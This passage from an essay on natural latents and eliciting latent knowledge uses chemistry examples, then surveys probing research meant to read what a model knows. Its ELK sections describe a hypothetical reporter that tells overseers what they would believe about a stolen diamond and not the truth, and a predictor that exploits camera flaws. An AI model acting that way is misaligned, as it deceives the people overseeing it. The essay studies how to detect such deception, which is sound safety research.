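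Mediation fails because there are trends down each column. Even if we already know that the metal is an alkali metal, we can still predict from an ionisation energy of 419 that it will catch fire, and from one of 496 that it will only fizz. The category leaves one full bit of shared information unexplained.

Using the group and the period together solves that problem, because they identify the metal. Once we know it's potassium, we can't learn anything new about one property from another. But redundancy gets worse, because a ratio of two metal atoms per oxygen atom fits four different metals.

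| Latent | Shared information left unexplained | Uncertainty given the energy | Given the oxide | Given the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkali metal or not | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 bits |
| Group and period | 0 | 0 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |

No category can meet both conditions exactly for all three observations. The oxide can at most separate the two families, and the reaction can't even do that, because both families contain metals that fizz. Only a category that includes all eight metals is fully redundant, and it explains nothing.

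The natural latent depends on which properties we observe. If we use only the ionisation energy and the oxide, "alkali metal" is an exact natural latent, since the oxide doesn't vary within a family and so leaves no trend to explain. All eight metals have different ionisation energies and different melting points, so if we use those two properties, the natural latent is the element itself. If we add silver to the list and use the proportions of the oxide and the chloride, silver is grouped with sodium, because both form compounds with two metal atoms per oxygen and one per chlorine. The natural latent is then the number of electrons a metal gives up, which is closer to a group in the old eight-column table than to a column in the modern one.

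### Which human categories should carry over

For a human category to be recoverable from another agent's model, redundancy matters most. The proof used the mediation of Bob's latent and the redundancy of Alice's, so if people can infer a category from either of two observations, it must be computable from whatever the other agent uses to connect them. People can infer "alkali metal" from either ionisation energies or oxides, even though the category doesn't explain the trends.

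Because mediation fails, a model that also predicts how violently a metal reacts needs more detail than the family provides. It may have no separate variable for alkali metals, only a more detailed one from which the family can be computed. A successful probe for the family is equally consistent with this model and with one that has a dedicated alkali-metal category.

Individual elements should carry over best, because almost any two careful measurements identify them. Families should carry over where several kinds of evidence support the same grouping. The placement of helium is less secure, because its chemistry fits one column and its electron configuration fits another. There is no such reason to expect agreement about whether lanthanum or lutetium belongs below yttrium, because two chemists can disagree about that and still make identical predictions about both metals.

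A natural latent can be a convention, such as the day of the week, rather than a natural kind. On many streets, either the shops' opening hours or the traffic would be enough to tell whether it is Sunday, and the day explains why the two are correlated. An agent that has to predict people would need something like our week, but an agent that only predicts the energies of crystals would not.

### Does the world meet the conditions?

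The theorem does not establish how often natural latents exist. Wentworth and Lorell state that some sets of observations have none, and that the interesting cases are usually approximate. Approximation can quickly make the guarantee worthless. With the 0.5 bits of uncertainty from the reaction with water, the bound allows a full bit of uncertainty, as much as there was originally about whether the metal was an alkali metal.

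They do give reasons to expect convergence where natural latents exist. A natural latent is the smallest summary that connects the observations, so a system with limited capacity would benefit from using it. It is also the largest summary that any one observation can supply, which makes it useful to a system that must work with missing inputs. They also point out that children learn new words from a handful of examples, so children must already have picked out most of the things a word could mean. These arguments are reasonable, but they are not part of the proof.

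*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds do converge, their similarity to each other explains it better than the world does. Its main example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black or white squares. One program scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another scores points for making a white border around a black centre. If both have limited memory, the first will develop categories for the top and bottom halves, and the second for the border and the centre. The programs have the same senses and world, and differ only in their goals.

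One commenter suggests putting both programs on the same board, so that each has to predict what the other will do and needs the other's categories to do it. Another defender of the hypothesis replies that it concerns agents with broad abilities, and a program that plays one small game has no need for most categories. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as science advanced. An agent could avoid natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but that would take far too much computation. The same defender says that a lack of convergence between systems with different goals would count against the hypothesis, as long as both had reached general abilities. That makes it testable in principle, though a defender could dismiss some failures by saying the systems weren't general enough.

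Other critics accept the theorem but doubt that the world meets its conditions. They point out that all the data models learn from come through human instruments. Cameras record roughly the light we can see, and people decide what to photograph, measure and write down. Pooling data sets gives a fuller record of what people have measured, but that is still only part of what exists. Defenders can answer that instruments have repeatedly forced people to accept things they weren't looking for, such as isotopes. The objection is also weaker for models trained on energies than for language models.

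Second, the critics argue that one theory rarely reduces neatly to another. Newton's mass and Einstein's are nearly the same at low speeds but behave differently at high speeds. In a simple gas, temperature is the average energy of the molecules' motion, but radiation also has a temperature and contains no molecules. Even the entropy of a gas depends on how finely a physicist divides its possible states.

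Natural latents can withstand much of this criticism. The theorem requires only that the old and new theories make nearly the same predictions about certain observations, as Newton's and Einstein's do at low speeds, so "mass" doesn't have to keep its meaning everywhere. Temperature doesn't need a single microscopic definition either, because a gas and the radiation in the same closed box settle at the same temperature, which we can measure from either one. Dividing the states of a gas more finely shifts its entropy by a constant but does not change its temperature. The critics do establish that each of these concepts carries over only within certain limits, and an agent cannot learn those limits from the theorem.

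Their third argument is that convergence may reflect the human scale. Photographs and text both come from people, who notice things on their own scale, such as dogs and chairs. A model trained only on the motions of galaxies or the folding of proteins might settle on categories that have no counterpart in ours. Defenders largely agree that systems must deal with the same environment to converge. The two sides disagree about what happens as systems become more capable and their environments overlap more. The evidence from atoms partly supports both sides. Models trained on energies grouped the halogens together, even though nobody can see an atom, but the models' agreement became uninformative on molecules unlike those in their training data.

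If the critics are right, today's models may well keep categories that people can understand, simply because they learn from people. That would be useful, but it would depend on training methods, which developers could change.

Some human categories may depend on having a human mind. In a comment on *The Plan − 2025 Update*, a reader suggests that love and humour are natural categories for people but not for an AI. An AI that predicts people well would still need to know what makes them laugh. But it is much less certain that it would extend the category of humour to new cases as we would, because people judge those cases partly by whether they are amused.

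### Where to look for diamond

Diamond itself is a promising case. The position of one carbon atom doesn't reveal whether the atom belongs to a diamond, but the positions of the atoms in any chunk of a few hundred do. So an agent that can explain why distant parts of a crystal resemble each other must have variables that determine whether the crystal is diamond, even if the agent thinks in terms of quantum fields rather than atoms. Those variables will contain more information than our category does, because the chunks also share the direction of their rows of atoms.

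The theorem doesn't specify where in the agent's model those variables are, but a recovered taxonomy can help locate them. If a probe finds carbon's family in the vectors at some layer, researchers have a candidate location and some evidence that the translation is short enough to write down. They could then check whether the candidate still predicts the model's answers about properties they didn't use to find it. This is worth trying where the model and its users are exposed to the same regularities, as they are with common elements and ordinary compounds.

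The match may not hold in cases that researchers haven't checked. Silver showed how a single addition can change which category a set of observations supports. Further training can also move the information elsewhere or split a category. Suppose the agent has learned only from chemical reactions and then begins to measure radioactivity. It now has a reason to separate carbon-14 from ordinary carbon, since half the atoms in a carbon-14 diamond would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Researchers could not tell from the direction they found earlier whether the agent will still count such a stone as diamond.

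## Eliciting latent knowledge through a recovered taxonomy

Whether a diamond is still in its vault is a matter of fact, whereas whether a stone made of carbon-14 counts as diamond is partly for people to decide. An AI may have the answer about the vault when the people watching do not. Finding our categories inside the AI is a smaller step towards reading out that answer than it looks, because a model that learns from human writing needs our categories to predict the writers, even if it predicts everything else in some other way.

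### Two reporters with the same training answers

Christiano and colleagues split the vault's AI into a *predictor*, which predicts what the camera will record, and a *reporter*, an extra output on the same network that answers questions. The reporter can use anything the predictor has computed. A direct translator reads the predictor's variables for the diamond, while a human simulator needs only the video and the actions.

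This table of the two reporters' answers follows one in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, plus a row for an obvious theft:

| Camera shows | What has happened | Human simulator: still there? | Direct translator: still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A diamond | A thief has taken it and faked the picture | Yes | No |
| An empty pedestal | A thief has taken it | No | No |

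The training cases resemble the top and bottom rows, where the reporters agree.

Better training data rules out some reporters that simulate a human observer, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who tampers with the camera on purpose and then labels the case truthfully. An ordinary observer would miss the trick, so a reporter that simulates one gets the answer wrong. A reporter that simulates a very careful observer, one who checks for every software flaw a person could think of, gets it right, but it still fails when the AI exploits an effect in the camera's transistors that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the reporter could then simulate a better-informed observer, and the problem would remain. In the worst case, the best available model of the world has no variable for diamonds, and people who adopted it could label only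 the video.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model on judgments of varying quality, along with information about how good the oversight was, and then asks the model for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. The model has to extrapolate from the evaluators in its training to a better one. It could extrapolate to a more careful person, which leads back to the transistors.

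### One taxonomy, two explanations

A language model that continues horoscopes well must group Aries, Leo and Sagittarius, because astrologers call them the fire signs and describe them in similar terms. A probe could probably recover all four astrological elements from the model's vectors. That would not show that the model uses fire signs to predict what happens to people born under them.

The periodic table is a far better scheme than the zodiac, but a model trained on chemists' writing has the same reason to represent it, which is that it helps predict the text. When a chemist writes "halogens such as chlorine and", the model needs the category to predict the next word. Chemists also report measurements such as boiling points, and predicting those takes some knowledge of matter. The model might compute a boiling point from our categories, or it might compute it from something quite different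 and use our categories only to choose the surrounding words.

Bayes' theorem shows how little a recovered taxonomy does to decide between these explanations. It multiplies the odds we started with by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(finding | the categories do the work) / P(finding | they only help to predict writers)

Suppose we start with even odds that a model uses our categories in its own reasoning, rather than only to predict what writers will say. Researchers who look for the categories might find them with probability 0.95 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so finding them moves the odds from 50:50 to about 51:49.

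Both probabilities are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. Even 0.99 and 0.80 would give odds of only 55:45. Repeating the study on other models wouldn't help much. Ten independent findings with the original ratio would bring the odds to 63:37, and ten language models trained on much the same text are nowhere near independent. Failing to find the taxonomy would be stronger evidence, because its probabilities under the two hypotheses are 0.05 and 0.10. That would lower the chance that the model uses our categories from 50% to 33%.

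### Findings that would count for more

A finding strongly favors one explanation over another only if it is much more likely under that explanation. Cases where the writers were wrong provide such findings. Many chemists in the 1860s thought beryllium resembled aluminium and gave it an atomic weight of about 14. Mendeleev put it in magnesium's column instead and lowered the weight to about 9, and later measurements proved him right.

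Suppose researchers trained a model only on texts from before Mendeleev's table, and removed the passages by the few chemists who already grouped beryllium with magnesium. A model that only tracked the writers' labels would group beryllium with aluminium. If the model's vector for beryllium lay near magnesium's instead, and its predictions about new beryllium compounds fit that grouping, the category would reflect the reported reactions rather than the label. If the probability of that result were, for example, 0.60 for a model that tracked the reactions and 0.10 for one that tracked the label, the result would move even odds to 86:14. The tests of use described earlier, in which researchers move an element's vector and check whether several answers change together, could also produce a likelihood ratio well above 1.06.

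Models that never saw human writing can also arrive at human categories. The models trained on energies grouped the halogens together. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts. These results show that a learner can develop our categories because they are useful for the task. They make it more likely that a language model shares our concepts, but they don't test whether it does.

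A category found in a model may not be in the layers that drive its decisions. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. Those layers may still hold the concepts in a form that the study's method could not detect.

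### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn

In the vault example, the dangerous plans are those that work for reasons outside human understanding. A search for human categories would miss those reasons, even if it found every category on the list.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such categories directly. Before each move, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations of the game. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and a worse one, and looked for a vector v that separates them at every step t:

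minimise Σ |vᵢ| subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's activations along the better and the worse continuation, and the calculation uses no human chess terms. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of v at zero, so the vector picks out something simple.

Most vectors found in this way are useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. They first gave examples of each candidate concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero and checked whether that version improved on new examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the vectors that they could rebuild more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

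Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They solved puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or explanation for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
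| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, the gain would be unlikely to arise by chance. Its cause is less certain because no grandmaster studied a comparison set of ordinary AlphaZero puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

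The concepts were also partly familiar. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later. Players know each of these ideas, but one player called a plan from the same concept "not natural". By a rough measure, the activations in one late layer spanned 7,857 independent directions for human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's games. So most of what the network represents may well overlap with human chess, but the rest can still decide a game.

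This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to extend the human taxonomy rather than only search for it in a model. But the grandmasters learned from worked solutions, and the people watching the vault have no equivalent of AlphaZero, which is strong enough at chess for its solutions to serve as an answer key.

### Reading a model that gives false answers

Experiments on language models have focused on an easier question, whether a probe can find the right answer when the model outputs a wrong one. The classic test is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, where Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

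"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. This training is ambiguous in the same way as the reporter's, because the correct answer and the model's output coincide on Alice's prompts. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer. Scores give the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes that followed Bob scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and probes on Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method, trained only on Alice's easy questions, scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, which closes about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. An anomaly detector trained only on normal activity from Alice's easy questions also separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's, with a score of about 0.95.

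In later layers, some probes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer that still gives nearly full accuracy. Christiano and colleagues had considered a similar rule, penalizing reporters that rely on what the predictor computes late, and found a case where it fails. If a thief disables the camera on Monday and decides on Tuesday whether to steal the diamond, the predictor can compute what the watchers will believe before it computes whether the diamond is stolen.

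The quirky models show that a network can hold a correct answer it doesn't output, but not that a probe has found a direct translator. A well-informed person would also give the correct answers, so a probe for what an expert would say would pass the same test.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) study a related problem in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and used a truth probe to score false claims those figures would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. They scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training the model on answers in character made it adopt the figure's identity in 98% of checks, but raised the scores of the false claims by only 0.05. A deeper form of character training raised them by 0.12. Training that makes a model broadly malicious raised the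 scores of harmful falsehoods about history by 0.28 and rotated the direction that the probe reads by about 55 degrees.

So the model can produce Darwin's opinion of the aether while separately representing that the aether doesn't exist. That is good evidence against the idea that a model's only notion of truth is that of the character it is playing. But modern physicists also think the aether doesn't exist, and their books are in the training data too. A model that tracked only what Darwin thought and what people think today would give the same results.

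Other recent tests have the same limit, often for good practical reasons. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines whether probes recover a model's usual belief while it plays a character, and discards every question on which the model's usual answer differs from the accepted truth. *MechELK* (2026) tests its method on quirky models and on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA can separate popular belief from expert belief, but experts supply the answers it counts as correct.

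Labels can also impose distinctions that the model doesn't make. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most probes have to classify every statement as true or false, including contested claims and claims about things absent from the training data. A probe that classifies the contested claim "Helium belongs in group 2" as false may reflect the convention of whoever wrote the labels.

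One way to avoid human labels is to search for a direction that behaves as truth should. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed looking for a probe whose probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can pass this test. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 whenever the question mentions a banana, and do the reverse for every other question. Its probabilities would always add up to 1, but it would detect only whether a question mentions a banana. A probe that tracks what a consistent person would believe also passes, so consistency can't separate the human simulator from the direct translator.

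Even a probe that works may not measure a settled belief. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a truth probe to a model's first answers and left it unchanged as the conversation continued. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the probe's output changed with the answer the model kept after the user replied. The probe seems to have tracked the model's commitment to an answer at least as much as any fixed record of the facts.

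The gap between probe results and models' answers also depends on the task and the model. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) found that probes recovered information about rhetorical analogies that open models failed to use when prompted. On analogies between stories, probing and prompting agreed. When prompted, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus scored 0.90 and 0.91, about the same as the probes. Some knowledge that seems hidden is therefore knowledge that a weaker model can't yet apply, which is a different problem from a reporter that conceals a theft.

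### How far a category can stretch

Suppose there were an automatic method for finding honest reporters. It takes a question, a set of easy cases that people answer perfectly, and a predictor. It returns a reporter that never wrongly answers yes, and that correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. Researchers who responded to the 2021 report noticed that one could repeat this method, adding the new cases to the easy set each time. If a suitable predictor always exists for the next round, the process continues until the reporter answers every case correctly.

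They find this suspicious, because extending a concept to strange cases seems to depend on what people value. In their example, a surgical robot turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and starves. Turning a diamond into its mirror image changes nothing its owner cares about. A reporter that extended "healthy" and "in the vault" correctly would have to treat the two cases differently, and easy factual questions contain no information about why. They present this as a puzzle and don't claim to have proved such a method impossible.

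Chemistry has milder cases. A reporter trained on chlorine, bromine and iodine might generalise to astatine and then to tennessine, of which chemists have made only a few atoms. Tennessine is in the halogens' column of the periodic table, but calculations suggest that it would gain an electron much less readily than chlorine. Whether to call it a halogen depends on whether a chemist cares more about its position or its behaviour.

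Critics reply that the argument starts with questions that have clear answers but ends with cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. The assumption that a suitable predictor always exists is plausible for the clear cases but much less so for the unclear ones. A reporter could also answer "ambiguous", and a planner could then avoid any plan that leads to that answer. Keeping a diamond safe therefore doesn't require deciding how to classify every possible arrangement of its atoms.

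The critics seem right about the vault, and Christiano and colleagues also restrict the problem to unambiguous questions. The dog example is harder to dismiss, because an owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would see a healthy animal and wouldn't think the case ambiguous. The reporter would have to detect that a familiar word no longer applied as its users intended, even though the users couldn't detect this themselves. A match between the model's categories and ours on ordinary cases is no evidence that the reporter could do this.

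### What shared categories make easier

The optimistic view is still reasonable. If a model does predict the world in our categories, a direct translator, which reports what the model represents, can be very small. Fifty linear probes on vectors of 8,192 numbers need about 410,000 weights, while the model has billions. A human simulator would need an entire model of how people reason, so training that favours simple reporters should favour the direct translator.

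That argument works well for a predictor trained only on video. It is weaker for a language model, which already contains a model of how people reason because it learned to predict their writing. The human simulator could be as small as the translator, since it would only need a short readout of what a person would say. The recovered taxonomy is evidence that both readouts are available.

Optimists reply that a model probably represents only a few things that behave like truth, such as what is the case and what people think is the case. Tracking what one particular celebrity would say about every sentence would be of little use to it. If researchers could list these candidates, they wouldn't need a large training set to choose between them. A handful of questions that people once got wrong and have since settled might be enough, provided the answers are not in the model's training text. This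 is the most promising route from a recovered taxonomy to an honest reporter, but it assumes that a model which knows something also represents whether an English sentence about it is true. AlphaZero is a counterexample, because its knowledge of chess is not connected to any sentences.

Shared words also make it easier to check a readout. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word both by looking inside the model and by using only the model's outputs. The researchers could recognise success at once because the secret was an ordinary word. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second personality inside the model to reveal what the model knows. Its reports are in plain language, so people can compare them with other evidence. But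 the second personality has to learn from examples, and the examples that people can label are consistent with both reporters.

Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing a reporter's answers across similar cases. For example, two nearly identical plans might both involve tampering, but the tampering shows on camera in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only where a person could see it is probably a human simulator. The comparison works only if the reporter uses the word "tampering" as people do. Even then it is not conclusive, because a more elaborate simulator could learn to give consistent answers.

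Mallen and colleagues note that a readout can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the people it assists, as long as it makes different mistakes. If the watchers and the readout each miss 10% of thefts independently, only 1% go undetected. A human simulator doesn't reduce the number of undetected thefts, because it misses the same ones as the watchers.
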